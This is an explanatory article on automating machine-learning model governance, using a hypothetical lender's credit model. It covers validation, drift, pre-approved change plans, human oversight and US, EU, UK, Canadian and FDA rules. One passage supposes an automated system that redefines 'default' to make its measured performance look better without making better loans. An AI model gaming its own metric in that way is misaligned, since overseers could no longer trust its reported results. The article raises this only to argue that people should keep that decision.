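# Automating machine-learning model governance: validation, retraining, fairness repair and human review

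## What model governance consists of and what automating it means

A machine-learning model is a program that a computer fits to past examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes by hand. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and public agencies use them to sort benefit claims. An organisation that relies on a model has to decide whether the model is good enough to use, notice when it no longer is, and respond. Model governance is the set of rules, checks and decisions that determine whether a model may be deployed, changed or retired. Much of its vocabulary comes from banking, where US supervisors published guidance on the subject in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026.

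Software can already do part of this work, such as counting errors, fitting new versions and blocking a faulty one from release. The question is which steps can run without a person and what an organisation loses when they do.

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications for personal loans a year and approves 60% of them. It uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of not repaying, and regularly refreshes that model with newer records. The lender learns whether a borrower has repaid about 12 months after making the loan. At any time, the outcomes of about 60,000 loans are therefore still unknown, and the lender never learns whether the 40,000 applicants it rejects each year would have repaid. It has to judge its current model by year-old loans to people whom an earlier version scored well.

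### The life of one model

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, lists five main roles around a model in its *Guideline E-23* (2025). The owner coordinates the model's development, use and upkeep. The developer designs and builds it. The reviewer examines it, the approver has the authority to permit its use, and the users rely on its output in their own decisions. Some of these roles can overlap, as when the owner is also the developer or a user.

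At the lender, the model's owner might be the head of consumer credit, who first writes down the model's purpose, which might be only to rank applicants for unsecured loans up to a certain size. The developer then chooses the data. OSFI expects the data to represent the population the model will serve. This is difficult here because the lender wants to score all 100,000 applicants but has repayment records only for those it accepted. Training, in which the computer fits the model to the records, is the most mechanical step in the model's life, but by then the developer has decided what counts as a failure to repay, which facts about an applicant the model may use, and how far back the records go.

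The next step is validation, in which people or systems independent of the developers test whether the model is fit for its stated use. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and two other banking agencies divide validation into three parts in their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Reviewers assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and keep checking the model as conditions change. The agencies also ask for effective challenge, which is critical review by someone with the competence, independence and authority to get a model changed or stopped. Automation makes this independence harder to judge. A test suite can run without the developers, but if they wrote the tests and chose the pass marks, it will miss the problems they overlooked.

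The approver reads the reviewer's findings and decides whether to approve the model. OSFI allows approval of a model with known weaknesses if the firm has put safeguards around them or can justify accepting them, so the approver must do more than check whether the model passed. Operations staff then release the model by moving it into the live system and testing that it works there as it should.

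From then on the owner monitors the model, chiefly for drift, which is a change over time in the data the model receives or in how that data relates to the outcome. If the lender starts advertising to students, its applicants get younger, and the data has drifted. If rents rise and people on a given income begin to default more often, the scores become wrong even though the applications may look the same. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's performance can decline while processor load and memory use stay normal. (MLOps means running machine learning in production.) One phishing-detection system in the review flagged drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. The lender would take five months to receive the roughly 41,000 requests that system handled in those 18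 seconds. Even with that much traffic, the lender would have to wait for borrowers to repay or default to learn that the link between income and default had changed.

When a model's performance slips, the lender can repair it in several ways. Recalibration adjusts only the model's output scores. If 8% of borrowers scored at 5% risk actually default, recalibration changes that score to 8% but keeps applicants in the same order. A lender that accepts the best 60% of applicants would then lend to the same people, whereas one that accepts everyone below a fixed risk limit would lend to fewer. Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can change the order of applicants.

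Fairness remediation means changing a model, its data or its decision threshold to reduce unjustified differences between groups, for example by dropping a variable that mostly tracks where people of one ethnicity live. Sometimes firms need to retire a model. The reasons OSFI gives include repeated breaches of monitoring limits and users overriding the model too often. Firms should keep the retired version for a while as a benchmark or fallback.

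These steps are repeated over a model's life. OSFI counts a change of parameters as a reason for a new review, along with significant changes in the data, a breach of performance limits or a scheduled date. Retraining changes parameters almost by definition, so a lender that retrained its model every quarter would trigger four rounds of review a year. Three newer versions would have replaced a model by the time the first loans made under it came due. This pace is much of the reason automation is appealing.

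### Four things to automate

"Automating" one of these steps can mean quite different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. An influential earlier scheme had placed automation on a single ladder of ten levels. Parasuraman and colleagues split it by function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree. A refresh of the lender's model divides up like this:

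| Function | In a refresh of the lender's model | What goes missing without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect new applications and repayments; record scores and decisions | Somebody who knows that a field on the form changed its meaning last spring |
| Analysing it | Measure drift; fit a candidate version and compare it with the incumbent, the version now in use | An explanation of why a number moved |
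| Choosing an action | Keep the incumbent, recalibrate, retrain, release the candidate or withdraw the model | A judgement about which errors matter more, and a person who made it |
| Carrying it out | Switch live applications to the new version; switch back if it fails | A last pause before applicants feel the effect |

Software for gathering and analysing is plentiful. Nirujan and colleagues found that the research concentrated on release and monitoring, with many ways to measure drift. But a test that detects a change often does little to show whether a parsing error or a seasonal swing caused it. The lender needs to know which, because retraining on badly parsed data would build the fault into the next version.

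Software can also choose, within limits. In compliance-as-code, engineers write requirements as machine-readable rules, and the release pipeline blocks any update that misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origins. A rule that accepts or rejects a candidate before it goes live is called a release gate. People still exercise judgement, but they do so when they set the threshold, before they have seen the candidates. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point in 2000 that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

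It is harder to say how well these arrangements keep working over years. Many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose architectures or prototypes, and fewer test them in long-running production. Human oversight gets less coverage than technical controls.

### Where the people stand

A person can be in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, watching the process and stepping in when needed; or over the loop, setting the goals and reviewing aggregate results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses these customary terms.

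A person in the loop would read every one of the lender's loan applications. At six minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time staff, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that reviewers facing high volumes end up rubber-stamping. A person on the loop would look only at flagged cases, which would save most of those hours but depend on the reviewer's alertness, which fades. A person over the loop would set a loss limit and read the monthly figures. This scales to any number of loans but is slow to reveal harm to an individual applicant. Darapaneni and colleagues advise combining these positions according to the stakes, so that a person might approve each loan above a certain value while software handles the rest.

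The lender also makes a second, much smaller stream of decisions about the model itself, consisting of a handful of releases, repairs and withdrawals a year. It could let software decide every loan and still have a person approve every new version of the model. Automating model governance takes people out of this smaller stream too. If people move over the loop in both streams, nobody looks closely at individual applicants or models, and mistakes show up mainly in the totals. The totals also reveal mistakes late, because repayment data runs a year behind.

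### What oversight needs in order to count

Human oversight means that people can understand, correct and stop an automated process, and have the time and authority to do so. Adding a person to the process does not guarantee any of that. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, collects cases where oversight existed mostly in name.

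Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four necessary conditions for effective human oversight. Overseers must have the causal power to change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. For an organisation setting up a review, this means reviewers need information, competence, time, authority and a working way to stop the system.

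The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes measures to keep reviewers informed and competent, such as plain-language reasons for each decision under review, confidence scores beside the outputs, and training built around known failures. The EDPS also wants organisations to re-examine their oversight whenever the system changes, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. A lender that regularly refreshes its model would need to repeat this review each time, which is easy to forget.

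Human reviewers can lack both the time and the authority to overrule an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers could formally overrule the result. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to overrule it, and according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The later checklist addresses the workload problem by setting a maximum workload per shift and requiring that operators do nothing else while they are overseeing the system.

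In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group never had the power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Australian officials who handled automated welfare-debt notices between 2016 and 2019, under the scheme known as Robodebt, had the power to override the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume and many of them processed the notices without proper review. This failed to meet the fourth condition in Sterz and colleagues, that reviewers want to reduce the risk. A lender that rewarded its model reviewers for the number of releases they cleared could have a similar problem.

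Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button. The EDPS asks that operators be able to halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. A lender using a scoring model is more likely to lack a fallback than to have a broken stop button. About 270 applications arrive every day whether or not the model is running, so being able to stop it is of little use unless somebody can restore an earlier version or decide the applications by hand.

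Even when an overseer has all of this, the organisation remains responsible. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI agent (a language-model system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step work) that services loans and proposes measures such as freezing an account. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day, at roughly a minute and a half each. They argue that if the freezes turn out to be discriminatory, the company is responsible for them, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the company designed the oversight badly. No court has yet divided responsibility between a company and its reviewer in such a case. According to the EDPS, if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

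## Deciding which decisions the system may take alone

An organisation can leave some governance decisions to software, let software take others within limits that people have agreed, and keep the rest for people. In practice it is tempting to automate whatever the engineers find easy to automate. The lender would do better to put five questions to each decision:

- How much harm follows if the decision is wrong?
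- Can the lender reverse it?
- How soon would an error show?
- Can the lender measure what it is trying to achieve?
- Does the decision involve a choice of values?

It makes sense to ask first whether a decision involves a choice of values, because if it does, that alone rules out leaving it to the system. A decision involves a choice of values if two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about what to do. For example, the lender might accept more defaults to lend to more people with short credit histories. Software can estimate how many defaults each option would bring, but a person has to choose between them and answer for the choice.

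Software needs to measure its goal to check its choices. Often it has only a proxy metric, a quantity the lender can measure early and use in place of the outcome that matters. For example, missed first payments are a proxy for default. Some borrowers miss a payment and then repay in full, so software should make decisions based on this proxy only within limits, if at all.

The other three questions together determine how much damage an error does before somebody stops it. Suppose a formatting error inflates applicants' recorded incomes and the approval rate jumps from 60% to 75%. The lender makes about 41 extra loans a day, notices within three days and switches the faulty version off. If one in five of those 123 borrowers defaults, the error has caused about 25 defaults. Now suppose a new version of the model ranks applicants slightly worse, so that the approval rate stays at 60% but the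 default rate rises by one percentage point. Nothing looks unusual until the first loans come due 12 months later. By then the lender has made 60,000 loans and can expect 600 extra defaults. In both cases the lender can restore the old version in minutes but cannot take back the loans it has already made.

Limits can reduce the damage. If the new version scores only a tenth of applications in its first year, the same mistake causes about 60 extra defaults. A lender that can tolerate 60 but not 600 could let software release the version with that limit. But a one-point difference is harder to distinguish from chance in 6,000 loans than in 60,000.

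A person makes any decision that involves a choice of values or has a goal nobody can measure. For other decisions, the lender estimates the worst damage the decision could plausibly cause before it is corrected. If the lender can accept that damage, the system decides alone. If it can accept the damage only with a cap, the system decides within limits, and if no workable cap is low enough, a person decides. People have to set the tolerable damage in advance, and the software should not be able to move a decision from one class to another.

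The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a similar set of tests on 4 November 2026, in a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that examiners may consider the consequences of an action, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much autonomy the system has. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the OCC suggests banks describe a system's boundaries in terms they can test. A bank could test a rule such as "retrain at most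 four times a year on these inputs", unlike "use good judgement when retraining". The same reasoning applies to the lender's scoring model, although it is neither generative nor an agent.

### Ten of the lender's decisions

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Error shows | Goal measurable? | Choice of values? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a corrupt data file | Low: a late refresh | Yes | Within days | Yes | No | Software |
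| Raise an alert about drift | Low: wasted staff time | Yes | Within days | Yes | No | Software |
| Fit a candidate for testing | None until release | Yes | In testing | Yes | No | Software |
| Restore the previous version after a technical fault | Low to medium | Yes | Within hours | Yes | No | Software |
| Recalibrate the scores | Medium | Scores yes, loans no | After about 12 months | Yes, but late | No | Software within limits |
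| Release a candidate retrained on the same inputs | High without a cap | Version yes, loans no | After about 12 months | Yes, but late | No, if people have fixed the limits | Software within limits |
| Add a new input | High | Version yes, loans no | After about 12 months or never | Partly | Often | A person |
| Move the approval cut-off | High | Cut-off yes, loans no | After about 12 months | Partly | Yes: losses against access to credit | A person |
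| Choose a fairness repair | High | Not for people already rejected | Perhaps never | Only after choosing a measure | Yes | A person |
| Change the definition of default | High | With difficulty | Perhaps never | No: it defines the measure | Yes | A person |

Fitting a candidate model and releasing it are different classes of decision, even though the same program may do both within a minute. A candidate on a test server cannot cause an applicant to be rejected, so the lender can let software fit as many candidates as it likes, provided it keeps count of them. The count matters because the best of 50 candidates can look good by luck.

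The lender should guard the definition of default more closely than any other setting, even though it looks technical. Suppose a loan counts as defaulted once a payment is 90 days late, and that 5% of borrowers reach that point while 8% reach 60 days. Moving the line to 60 days would raise the measured default rate from 5% to 8% without any borrower behaving differently, and the next version of the model would learn to avoid people who pay late but in full. Moving it to 120 days would lower the measured rate and immediately make the lender's results look better. A system that could change the definition could therefore improve its measured performance without making better loans, and no later test would reveal this because they would all use the new definition.

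Even the safest automatic decision, rejecting a corrupt file, needs a condition. Rejecting one file does almost no harm, but if the software keeps rejecting corrupt files from one partner website, the people who apply through that website disappear from the training data. The lender should count its automatic decisions and send a run of similar ones to a person.

The same decision can also belong in different classes for different models. The three US banking agencies measure a model's materiality by its purpose and by how much business depends on its output. For an immaterial model, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may do little more than list it and monitor whether it becomes material. If a model forecasts call-centre traffic, the lender could let software retrain it without any of the limits that the credit model needs.

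### A pre-approved change plan

When software may take decisions within limits, those limits need to be written down. A pre-approved change plan sets out which changes the lender may release without fresh approval and which tests they must pass. Medical-device regulation has developed the idea furthest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it a predetermined change control plan, and in its final guidance of December 2024 it asks manufacturers for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to cover how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update.

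With a plan, the approver accepts a procedure that will produce model versions nobody has seen yet, rather than a particular version with its test results. The reviewer therefore has to test the procedure, for example by running it on several years of old records to see which versions it would have released and when. In 2020 many lenders offered payment holidays, which kept struggling borrowers out of the default figures. The test can show the lender, before the plan affects any applicant, whether the procedure would have retrained on those records and released a model that was too optimistic.

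A plan for the lender's credit model might look like this.

Software may refit the same type of model to newer repayment records, using the same inputs, up to four times a year. It may also recalibrate the scores. A person must decide on any other change, including new inputs, new kinds of loan and a new cut-off. Listing permitted changes is safer than listing forbidden ones, because a change that nobody thought of then goes to a person.

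**Tests.** The candidate and the incumbent both score about 15,000 loans from the latest quarter with known outcomes, which neither version saw in training. The candidate must rank the borrowers at least as well as the incumbent, and its predicted default rate must be within half a percentage point of the actual rate. The plan fixes the data, measures and pass marks beforehand, because a team that picks them after seeing the results can usually find a comparison that favors its candidate.

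Passing the tests should not be enough to release a candidate model that would greatly change the lender's business. When the lender approves everyone below a fixed risk cutoff, a new version can change the approval rate. If the plan allows a change of up to two percentage points per release, four releases in the same direction could raise the rate from 60% to 68%, which means 8,000 more loans a year, without breaking the limit. The plan therefore also needs a limit on the total change since the last version a person approved. With a cumulative limit of three points, software could raise the rate to 62% on its own, but a person would have to review a candidate that would raise it to 64%. The lender can limit changes in the gaps between groups of applicants in the same way.

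The lender suspends the plan and returns decisions to a person if two candidate models in a row fail their tests, if it has to restore an earlier version, if missed first payments rise by a fifth, or if the application form or the law changes. The current model keeps running during a suspension unless it is causing the problem. Each trigger needs a named person to receive the alert and a deadline for responding. Otherwise, the suspension may drag on until someone lifts it out of impatience, without finding the cause.

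**Expiry date.** Fifteen months is a good term for the plan. By then the lender has repayment results for a full quarter of loans made under the first automatic release, so it can for the first time compare the plan's test results with what borrowers did. If nobody renews the plan, the current version stays in use but software can't release new ones. Without an expiry date, a plan written for a time of low unemployment could still be running in a recession.

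### What the rules let firms change

The guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued on 17 April 2026 gives banks a lot of freedom on paper. It replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. It does not list changes that need approval. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but an urgent business need can justify using it earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. How often they validate it afterwards depends partly on how often and how far the model changes. According to the law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also give less weight than before to the organisational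 separation of validators from developers. A bank that automates its validation may welcome that change, but it then needs another way to protect the validators' independence.

The hypothetical lender might fall outside the guidance. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the lender would issue only $600 million in loans a year at $10,000 each. The agencies' definition of a model also excludes deterministic rules, so a release gate that compares two test scores would not count as a model, although the credit model it releases would.

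The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the April guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the request was still only planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap for national banks, though it too creates no new requirements. If a national bank let an AI agent retrain its credit model, examiners could consider the model under the April guidance and the agent under the November framework. The OCC warns that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications, as Steptoe note in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework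 For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, allows something close to a pre-approved change plan. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this check itself. Under *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* gives a new intended purpose and a new software architecture as examples of changes that require a new assessment.

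The lender's model may not count as one that "continues to learn", since it stays fixed between quarterly releases. Even if it does not, the Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The lender therefore has a good reason to write its change plan before that assessment and include it in the file.

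Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limitations, override its output, stop it safely and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. It does not require a person to approve each update or each loan. Only certain biometric identification systems require two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data that the system later receives. The lender retrains on data from the people it accepted, so its plan should include a test for feedback loops.

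None of these duties applies to the lender yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to run the assessments. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43 is in Section 5, but the provider's duty to carry out an assessment is in Section 3, so the exemption for planned changes should in practice start to matter on the same date.

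Unlike the banking supervisors, the FDA examines each plan itself. Once it has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes under the agreed protocol without a new submission, provided the device keeps its intended use.

In Britain and Canada, banks themselves set the limits on what a system may change alone. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to grade models by importance and complexity and to match the depth of validation to the grade. Models that recalibrate themselves are not exempt, so a bank has to decide how much self-adjustment one validation covers and when small changes have added up to a different model. In Canada, Guideline E-23 from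 the banking regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI treats a change of parameters as a reason for review, so a lender could not avoid reviewing retraining just by calling it routine. But it could scale the review to the risk, and automated tests under a plan might supply much of the evidence.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What can change without fresh approval | Who sets the boundaries |
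|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies' guidance | In effect, not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI | No fixed list; depends on the model's importance | The bank |
| EU AI Act | Binding; applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Changes planned and documented at the initial assessment | The provider, which assesses its own credit model |
| FDA change control plans | In effect | Changes listed in an authorised plan | The manufacturer proposes, the FDA authorises |
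| PRA SS1/23 | In effect for banks with approved internal models | No fixed list; validation matches the model's grade | The bank |
| OSFI E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | No fixed list; new parameters prompt a review scaled to risk | The institution |

No outside body in these five regimes routinely reads a credit model's change plan before it takes effect, so a weak plan will go ahead unless someone inside the firm has the authority to reject it.

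### The cost of waiting for approval

Critics of approval rules argue that the rules keep faulty models in use while repairs wait for approval. The US experience gives this argument some support. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and many in the industry found it too prescriptive. The agencies rewrote it partly in response to these complaints. FedScoop reported in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* that one of the three agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has also acknowledged that banks may need flexibility to test and improve new technology in small steps.

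The lender can estimate how many defaults a delay causes. Suppose a good update would cut its default rate by one percentage point, and approval takes eight weeks. The lender makes about 9,200 loans in that time, so the delay causes about 92 defaults. A bad update that raises the rate by one point and goes unnoticed for a year causes 600. If reviewers caught every bad update, more than about 13% of the updates they saw would have to be bad for the review to prevent more defaults than it caused. If they caught half, the figure would be nearly a quarter. Decent automated tests might well keep the share of bad updates below that, in which case a slow review of every routine update would do more harm than good.

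But by the same calculation, a quick review is better than none. If approval takes one week, the delay leads to about 12 additional defaults, and a review that catches every bad update is worthwhile once 2% of updates are bad. The calculation also leaves out harms that do not appear as defaults, such as wrongly rejecting people whose repayment the lender will never observe, and these are a reason to keep reviewing even when the default figures are good.

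A change plan removes the wait for routine updates, so the lender's reviewers can spend their time on other changes. It does not help with unforeseen faults. For many of these, the quickest safe response is to restore an earlier version, which software can do alone while people work on the repair. If the earlier version has the same fault, the lender might use the repaired model on a small share of applications and monitor it closely before validation is complete, as the US agencies allow in urgent cases.

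## Automating validation: tests a machine can run and judgements it cannot settle

The lender's change plan contains two tests, one of how well a candidate model ranks borrowers and one of its predicted default rate, but a full validation contains many more. Software can run nearly all of them, and it runs them the same way every time, which an analyst may not. But it is much worse at detecting when a test measures the wrong thing.

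### The tests, in the order a reviewer runs them

Validation starts with the data. Software can compare each file with a written description of its columns and reject one with a missing column, a negative income or a duplicate loan. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested such checks on 280 extracts from four scientific datasets after planting a fault in half of them. A program based on the datasets' documentation found 92 of the 140 faults and raised no false alarms. Many of the faults it missed can be found only by comparing columns or considering units. The lender would have the same difficulty if a partner website began sending monthly income in the annual-income field, because $4,000 is a possible value for either.

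The reviewer then refits the model from the stored data, code and settings to check whether the result is the same. Some systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed compute a hash of these inputs, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single file. A matching hash shows that the reviewer has the developer's model, but that model may still contain mistakes.

The live version of a model needs checking too. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built an artificial credit scorecard and planted faults in it. One fault made the live scorecard give borrowers who had used most of their credit limit a weight of +0.7 instead of −0.4. This raised a test applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the cut-off of 550, and so turned a rejection into an approval. Another fault understated the risk of default by 4.6 percentage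 points for anyone who had used exactly 80% of the limit. The scorecard still rejected those applicants, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed the fault. A fixed set of 40 inputs that included the boundary values exposed both faults.

The lender tests accuracy on loans made after the training period, because the model will score applicants in conditions it has not seen. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Calibration is checked by comparing the predicted default rate with the actual one. In a test on 15,000 loans with a true default rate of 5%, chance alone can move the observed rate by about 0.35 percentage points either way, so the plan's half-point limit leaves only a little room for real error.

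A model can be accurate overall and still give individuals arbitrary answers. To test stability, software can refit the model 20 times, leaving out a different tenth of the loans each time, and count the applicants who switch between approval and rejection. If 3% of 100,000 applicants a year switch, 3,000 people get an answer that depends on which records happened to be in the training file.

Sensitivity tests change one input at a time and measure how the score changes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare after six months, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies understated the risk of a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point. A script that could only query the models found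 all 24 flaws. But Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave the script a list of ten risk factors whose direction doctors had already established. At the lender, a credit expert would have to write that list.

Software can also repeat the accuracy tests for every segment of borrowers. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's cases, the developer described the calibration as acceptable, although one segment had 45 defaults against an expected 20. Choosing the segments is difficult, because a lender that tests 40 at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if the model is fine.

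Comparing a complex model with a simple benchmark shows whether the added complexity is justified. Liu and Yang's neural networks did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. On later patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes they studied, compared with 0.791 and 0.789 for the networks.

The last step is documentation. Software can fill in much of it from the training records and check that every figure in the report matches the results file. In another of Dong's experiments, such checks flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the underlying files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

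### Rules as code

The lender can enforce the change plan's two tests and its ban on new inputs through compliance-as-code, in which software blocks any release that fails a rule. After the tests, the pipeline sends the results to a policy engine, a program that applies the rules and returns "allow" or "deny".

The review by Nirujan and colleagues describes a fail-closed design, in which a model cannot advance if required evidence is missing. In a fail-open pipeline, a candidate would advance even if its fairness test crashed. Another design adjusts the rules to the risk and requires a fairness evaluation and human approval only when the stakes are high.

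The engine should leave a record that an outsider can check. CrossAudit, the auditing system that Dong studied, issues a receipt for work that passes. The receipt identifies the exact version of the work and of the rulebook, and includes a hash of all the findings, which anyone can recompute from the stored evidence. The system also separates findings that code has verified from those based on a language model's reading. The lender would want to add who overrode a rule and why.

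There is little evidence on how well all this works in practice. Nirujan and colleagues searched six databases and kept 29 of the 2,590 records they found. They added 11 studies by following citations and four from the programmes of 2026 conferences, for a total of 44. Another team could reasonably have chosen different studies, because the boundaries of the subject are unclear. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two reviewers scored 0.43 when they screened titles and abstracts and only 0.28 on the full texts, before settling their differences by discussion.

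The most mature mechanisms in those studies are those a pipeline can log or enforce, such as drift monitors, provenance records and policy gates. Many of the studies acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer explain how to assign responsibility for it or evaluate how well people and software work together. Nirujan and colleagues mapped the studies to stages of a model's life and found 34 entries for deployment and one for data labelling, which determines what the model learns to predict.

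Everyday practice lags behind the research. One study in the review found that 85 open-source projects that already used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups. An automated rule cannot check these results unless they are logged. Another study of 53,925 repositories found that developers adopted lightweight experiment trackers far more readily than drift monitoring or validation after release.

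### A model that passes every test and is wrong

Suppose the lender records a default when a payment is 90 days late within 12 months of the loan. Of the 15,000 loans it makes in a quarter, 10,000 go to salaried borrowers and 5,000 to self-employed ones. About 4% of the salaried borrowers and 7% of the self-employed default, for a total of about 750 defaults, or 5% of all loans.

The collections department then starts offering a new payment schedule to salaried borrowers who are 60 days late and collects the payments straight from their wages. A borrower who accepts counts as up to date again. Of the 400 salaried borrowers who would have defaulted, 300 accept. Their new schedules run past the 12-month point, so the lender records their loans as good. Later, 240 of them stop paying again.

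| Default rate | Salaried | Self-employed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new policy | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Recorded after it | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| True rate after it | 3.4% | 7% | 4.6% |

A candidate trained on the new records predicts a default rate of 3%, which matches the test records. It is well calibrated for both groups, its inputs have not drifted, the training run reproduces exactly and the report matches the files. The incumbent still predicts 5%, two points above the recorded rate, so it appears faulty. But the incumbent is off by 0.4 points from borrowers' actual default rate and the candidate by 1.6, so the lender's rules would replace the more accurate model with the less accurate one.

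The candidate now scores salaried applicants at about 30% of their true risk. A salaried applicant with a 10% risk gets a score of 3% and ranks ahead of a self-employed applicant with an 8% risk. If the lender accepts the best 60% of applicants, as before, its approval rate stays the same and does not trigger the change plan's limit.

Recorded defaults can fall even when nobody has changed the definition of default. A monitor would detect the fall, but nobody can tell from the records alone whether borrowers have started paying or the lender has stopped counting their missed payments as defaults. Somebody has to ask the collections department. Software can then take over again, for example by counting a rescheduled loan as a default or by comparing the recorded outcomes with the cash received.

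A similar problem arose in health insurance claims in 2018, when the way laboratories recorded low kidney function changed. A model trained on one version of the outcome in 2017 missed many of the next year's cases. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) fixed this by combining six versions of the outcome into one, whose frequency stayed at about 2.5% to 3.1% from year to year. To combine them, the researchers had to know that all six meant the same thing. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls such changes "definition-level shifts" and cites the redefinition of sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction.

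For credit models, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes how to look for the symptoms. The researchers train a model on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, test it on loans from 2016, and check whether the relationship between inputs, recorded outcomes and predictions has held. An audit like this could show the hypothetical lender that salaried borrowers suddenly looked much safer, but it could not reveal the new payment schedules.

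### Other questions without a pass mark

The data may also be unsuitable for the model's intended use. Suppose the lender has approved people with short credit histories only if they had high incomes. In its records, short histories look safe, and the tests don't reveal the problem because the test loans went through the same filter. The model then scores a low-income applicant with a short history, a kind of borrower missing from its training data. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, where the choice of which patients to observe can make a weak signal look predictive. Software can count how many past borrowers resemble a new applicant, but a person has to decide the minimum number required.

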